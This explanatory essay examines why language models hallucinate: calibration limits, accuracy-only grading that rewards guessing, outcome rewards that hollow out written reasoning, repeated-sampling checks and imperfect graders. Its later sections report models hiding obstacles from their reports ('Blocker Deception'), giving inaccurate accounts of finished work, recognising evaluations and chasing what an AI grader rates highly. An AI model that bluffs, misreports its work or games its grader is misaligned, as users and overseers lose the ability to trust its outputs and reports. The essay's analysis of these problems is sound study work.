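With perfect calibration, the guaranteed error rate is about 19% for a billion examples and about 8% for a million. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), an updated version published in Nature, reports that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the link between one-off facts, calibration and errors.

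Missing facts can't explain every case of output that is worse than the training data. The fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder made far more syntax errors than its training set contained, although syntax follows strict patterns. The same bound covers such errors, because a model also fails the quiz when it can't represent a pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two. It can't tell whether a sentence containing "completely out of" began with "she" or "he", so it must get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong half the time.

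A more recent failure was counting letters. DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 every time. It receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. R1 spelled the word out in its reasoning before answering and counted correctly.

### Whether models can avoid such errors

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. For example, a program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never state a falsehood. The lower bound on error rates applies to models that match their training data, and post-training can make a model match that data less closely.

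Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that hallucination is mathematically inevitable for any model. Their central proof lists every possible model and every possible question, then defines the true answer to question number i as something other than what model number i outputs, so every model is wrong at least once. The proof is standard, but it counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and it does not show how often people ask such questions. Mohsin and colleagues do consider refusal when they discuss questions that no program can always answer, and object that refusing leaves a model incomplete. It does, but a refusal is much less likely to mislead someone than a false answer.

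Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid errors by giving up calibration. They use an earlier version of the theory, in which true statements are rare and nothing distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. They define a model's innovation as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. Under these assumptions, if one in 365 unseen statements is true and a model's innovation is 30%, then on average 29.9% of its output will be false. Poor calibration doesn't reduce errors unless it stops the model from saying anything new, and a larger corpus doesn't reduce them while the model keeps innovating.

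The result depends on the assumption that unseen truths look just like unseen falsehoods. This is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can correctly work out sums that are not in its training data. New statements are therefore most likely to be wrong where there is no pattern to learn.

Some false answers don't come from missing knowledge. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found that in 16% to 47% of hallucinations by models trained to follow instructions, the model had given substantial probability to the right answer. The share rose with the size of the model. The researchers attribute this to the way instruction training sharpens the output, which reduces accuracy when the favoured answer is wrong.

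Models differ widely in how reliably they decline to answer when they don't know. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 invented species names and explicitly allowed them to reply "NA" if they didn't know a species. Overall, 33.6% of the replies described a species that doesn't exist. The rate was 0.5% for GPT-5-nano, 2.5% for GPT-5 and 92% for a small Llama model. GPT-5-nano is the smallest model in its family, so a model evidently doesn't need the most knowledge to avoid this kind of error.

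### Grading that rewards guessing

Reward can undo this caution. Suppose a correct answer scores one point and anything else, including "I don't know", scores zero. A guess with probability c of being right scores c on average, so guessing is better than saying "I don't know" whenever c is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average.

If a wrong answer costs L points, guessing earns

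c − L(1 − c)

This is above zero only when c is greater than L/(1 + L). The table shows the average score for guessing, while "I don't know" always earns zero:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
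| Guess only above | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential tests of language models. Nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave a little, though possibly less than for a fair answer with factual errors. Some of these tests use language models as graders, which sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics, and this further rewards bluffing.

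The same arithmetic applies in reinforcement learning, where a verifiable reward usually gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. If one answer in a group is right, GRPO makes the honest "I don't know" answers in that group less probable, along with the false ones.

The 2026 version of the paper shows how much this kind of grading can hide. The researchers asked two OpenAI models the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test, first without further instructions and then with a statement that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should always make its best guess.

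| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |

Without instructions, o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When GPT-5-mini had to guess, its right answers rose by 5.8 points and its wrong answers by 55.9 points. It had therefore mostly been declining questions it would have gotten wrong, and ordinary grading counted this against it.

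These results show that the incentive exists, but not how many of today's errors it causes. Developers also train models to decline to answer, as GPT-5-mini's results show. A model can still be highly accurate and bluff often. Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had the highest accuracy up to that point on a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis, at 57%. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a false answer to nearly nine in ten.

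Some newer tests penalize fabrication. One for legal work, described in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), gives zero on its main measure to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. A model therefore scores better by leaving out a doubtful citation, unless the brief requires one. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passes this test more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2.

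### Right answers with empty reasoning

A reward for the final answer also ignores the reasoning before it. The base-model solution in which two arithmetic mistakes cancelled out would have earned full marks. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested what such rewards do to written reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning on each of 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, and measured two properties of its reasoning before and after:

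- **Causal importance.** The researchers cut the reasoning off at each token, made the model answer at once, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full reasoning. If the two hardly differ, the answer didn't depend on the reasoning.
- **Sufficiency.** They deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times.

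Accuracy generally improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On one task, which asks for a series of changes to a grid of numbers, the model got better at giving the final grid while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

Yu and colleagues trained other copies to answer directly, to test whether the reasoning improved the answers. On tasks where both measures were low, these copies scored about five points higher on average than those trained to reason. On the other tasks, the copies trained to reason scored about 18 points higher. The models had apparently learned to solve some tasks without reasoning, and the reward did not encourage useful reasoning text.

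Two remedies worked. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 64 examples of reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini before applying reinforcement learning. Sufficiency then reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1 without the examples. Adding either measure to the reward also improved the reasoning, without lowering accuracy.

Neither measure checks whether the reasoning is valid, so a clear argument for a wrong answer could score well on both. The main models had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger models working on harder problems may depend more on the reasoning they write. But the experiment shows that even many right answers aren't evidence that the model reached them through the explanations it wrote.

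Models' reports on their finished work have a similar weakness. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under "Blocker Deception". On most other alignment tests the models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising evaluations, so its behaviour in tests may be a poorer guide to its behaviour at work.

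OpenAI had already called off a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model's reports to users about what it had and hadn't done were sometimes inaccurate, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting.

None of this identifies the cause. A judge that reads only the report and prefers finished work would reward a model for leaving the obstacle out. People also leave awkward details out of their reports, so imitation may contribute. Lack of ability is less likely, because extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

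### When agreement between answers means something

Users can't see a model's training, but they can ask it the same question twice. If it is guessing at a birthday, two answers will rarely match. The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it declined. The published scores imply the following results:

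| Model | Wrong, single answer | Wrong, after the check | Given answers that were right, single answer | Given answers that were right, after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 72% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 53% | 75% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 51% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 55% | 63% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. It also reduced right answers by 3 to 13 percentage points. GPT-5 was still wrong on a quarter of the questions where its answers agreed.

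Asking a model the same question twice can reveal a guess, because guesses tend to differ, but it can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Suppose a model knows the answer to 60% of questions, repeats a misconception on 20% and guesses wildly on the rest. Its two answers will match on about 80% of the questions, and three quarters of the matching answers will be right. Asking a third time would barely help, because the model would repeat its misconceptions, as it does at a low temperature. DeepSeek-V3's wrong counts of the letter D would often have matched too.

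Post-training makes agreement between a model's samples weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because it narrows the model's answers whether or not they are right. If a post-trained model gives the same wrong answer to a question 95% of the time, two samples will usually match, even if the base model's answers would have varied more.

Reliability on longer tasks is ambiguous in the same way. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test on real spreadsheets and reports correctly in all five of its attempts. That figure is consistent with either of two cases, or anything in between. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the model would answer correctly about 91% of the time, and a user could catch most errors by running it again. If it always got the same questions right and always failed the others, it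 would answer correctly 62.5% of the time, and running it again would not reveal the errors.

### When better context helps

Context helps most when the model lacks a fact, such as a person's birthday. The model can usually read the fact from a document, so searching the web or pasting in a source removes the cause of the error. Context does less to prevent calculation errors. Kalai and colleagues add that a model trained to guess still has the same incentive to guess when a search finds nothing.

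A model may also fail to stick to a source it has been given. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, experts assessed four models' analyses of safety incidents and found fabricated or inaccurate information in 11% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29% for Grok 3, 32% for GPT-4o and 61% for o3. The best and worst of these are both reasoning models, so a user can infer little from that label about how often a model invents things.

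Users can also tell a model how much a mistake would matter. When Kalai and colleagues told the four leading models that declining would earn half a point, all four scored higher under the equivalent penalty for wrong answers. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. The models declined more often as the stated stakes rose, but at the two highest penalties each would still have scored better by declining every question.

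A separate remedy is to write a prompt that implies higher-quality output. This makes sense when the model could do better but is continuing a poor example, as Codex did when its prompt contained buggy code. It won't supply a fact the model doesn't know, such as a person's birthday.

### Where an independent check matters most

Training against an imperfect judge removes the errors the judge detects and leaves the rest. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 70 are correct, 20 have faults the tests catch, and 10 have faults the tests miss. Keeping only the programs that pass leaves 80, and one in eight of those is faulty. Running the same tests again would find none of the 10 faulty programs, while a reviewer who catches half of all faults, whatever their kind, would find five.

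The example involves only selection, but reinforcement learning can also make the hidden faults more common if they help a program to pass. A high score from the judge used in training is therefore poor evidence of quality. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. That is one commentator's impression, but it is relevant to anyone who asks a second AI model to approve such work, since that model may rate the same things highly as the grader did.

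A reader has less to check if the reward measured exactly what the user wants. When Lean accepts a proof, for example, the reader mainly needs to confirm that the theorem is stated as intended. For prose, advice and research summaries, the reward is a proxy, and training may have rewarded persuasiveness itself. Such output needs a check that wasn't used in training, such as looking up the cited source or asking someone who knows the subject. For an agent's account of its own work, that means opening the files to see whether the work was done.
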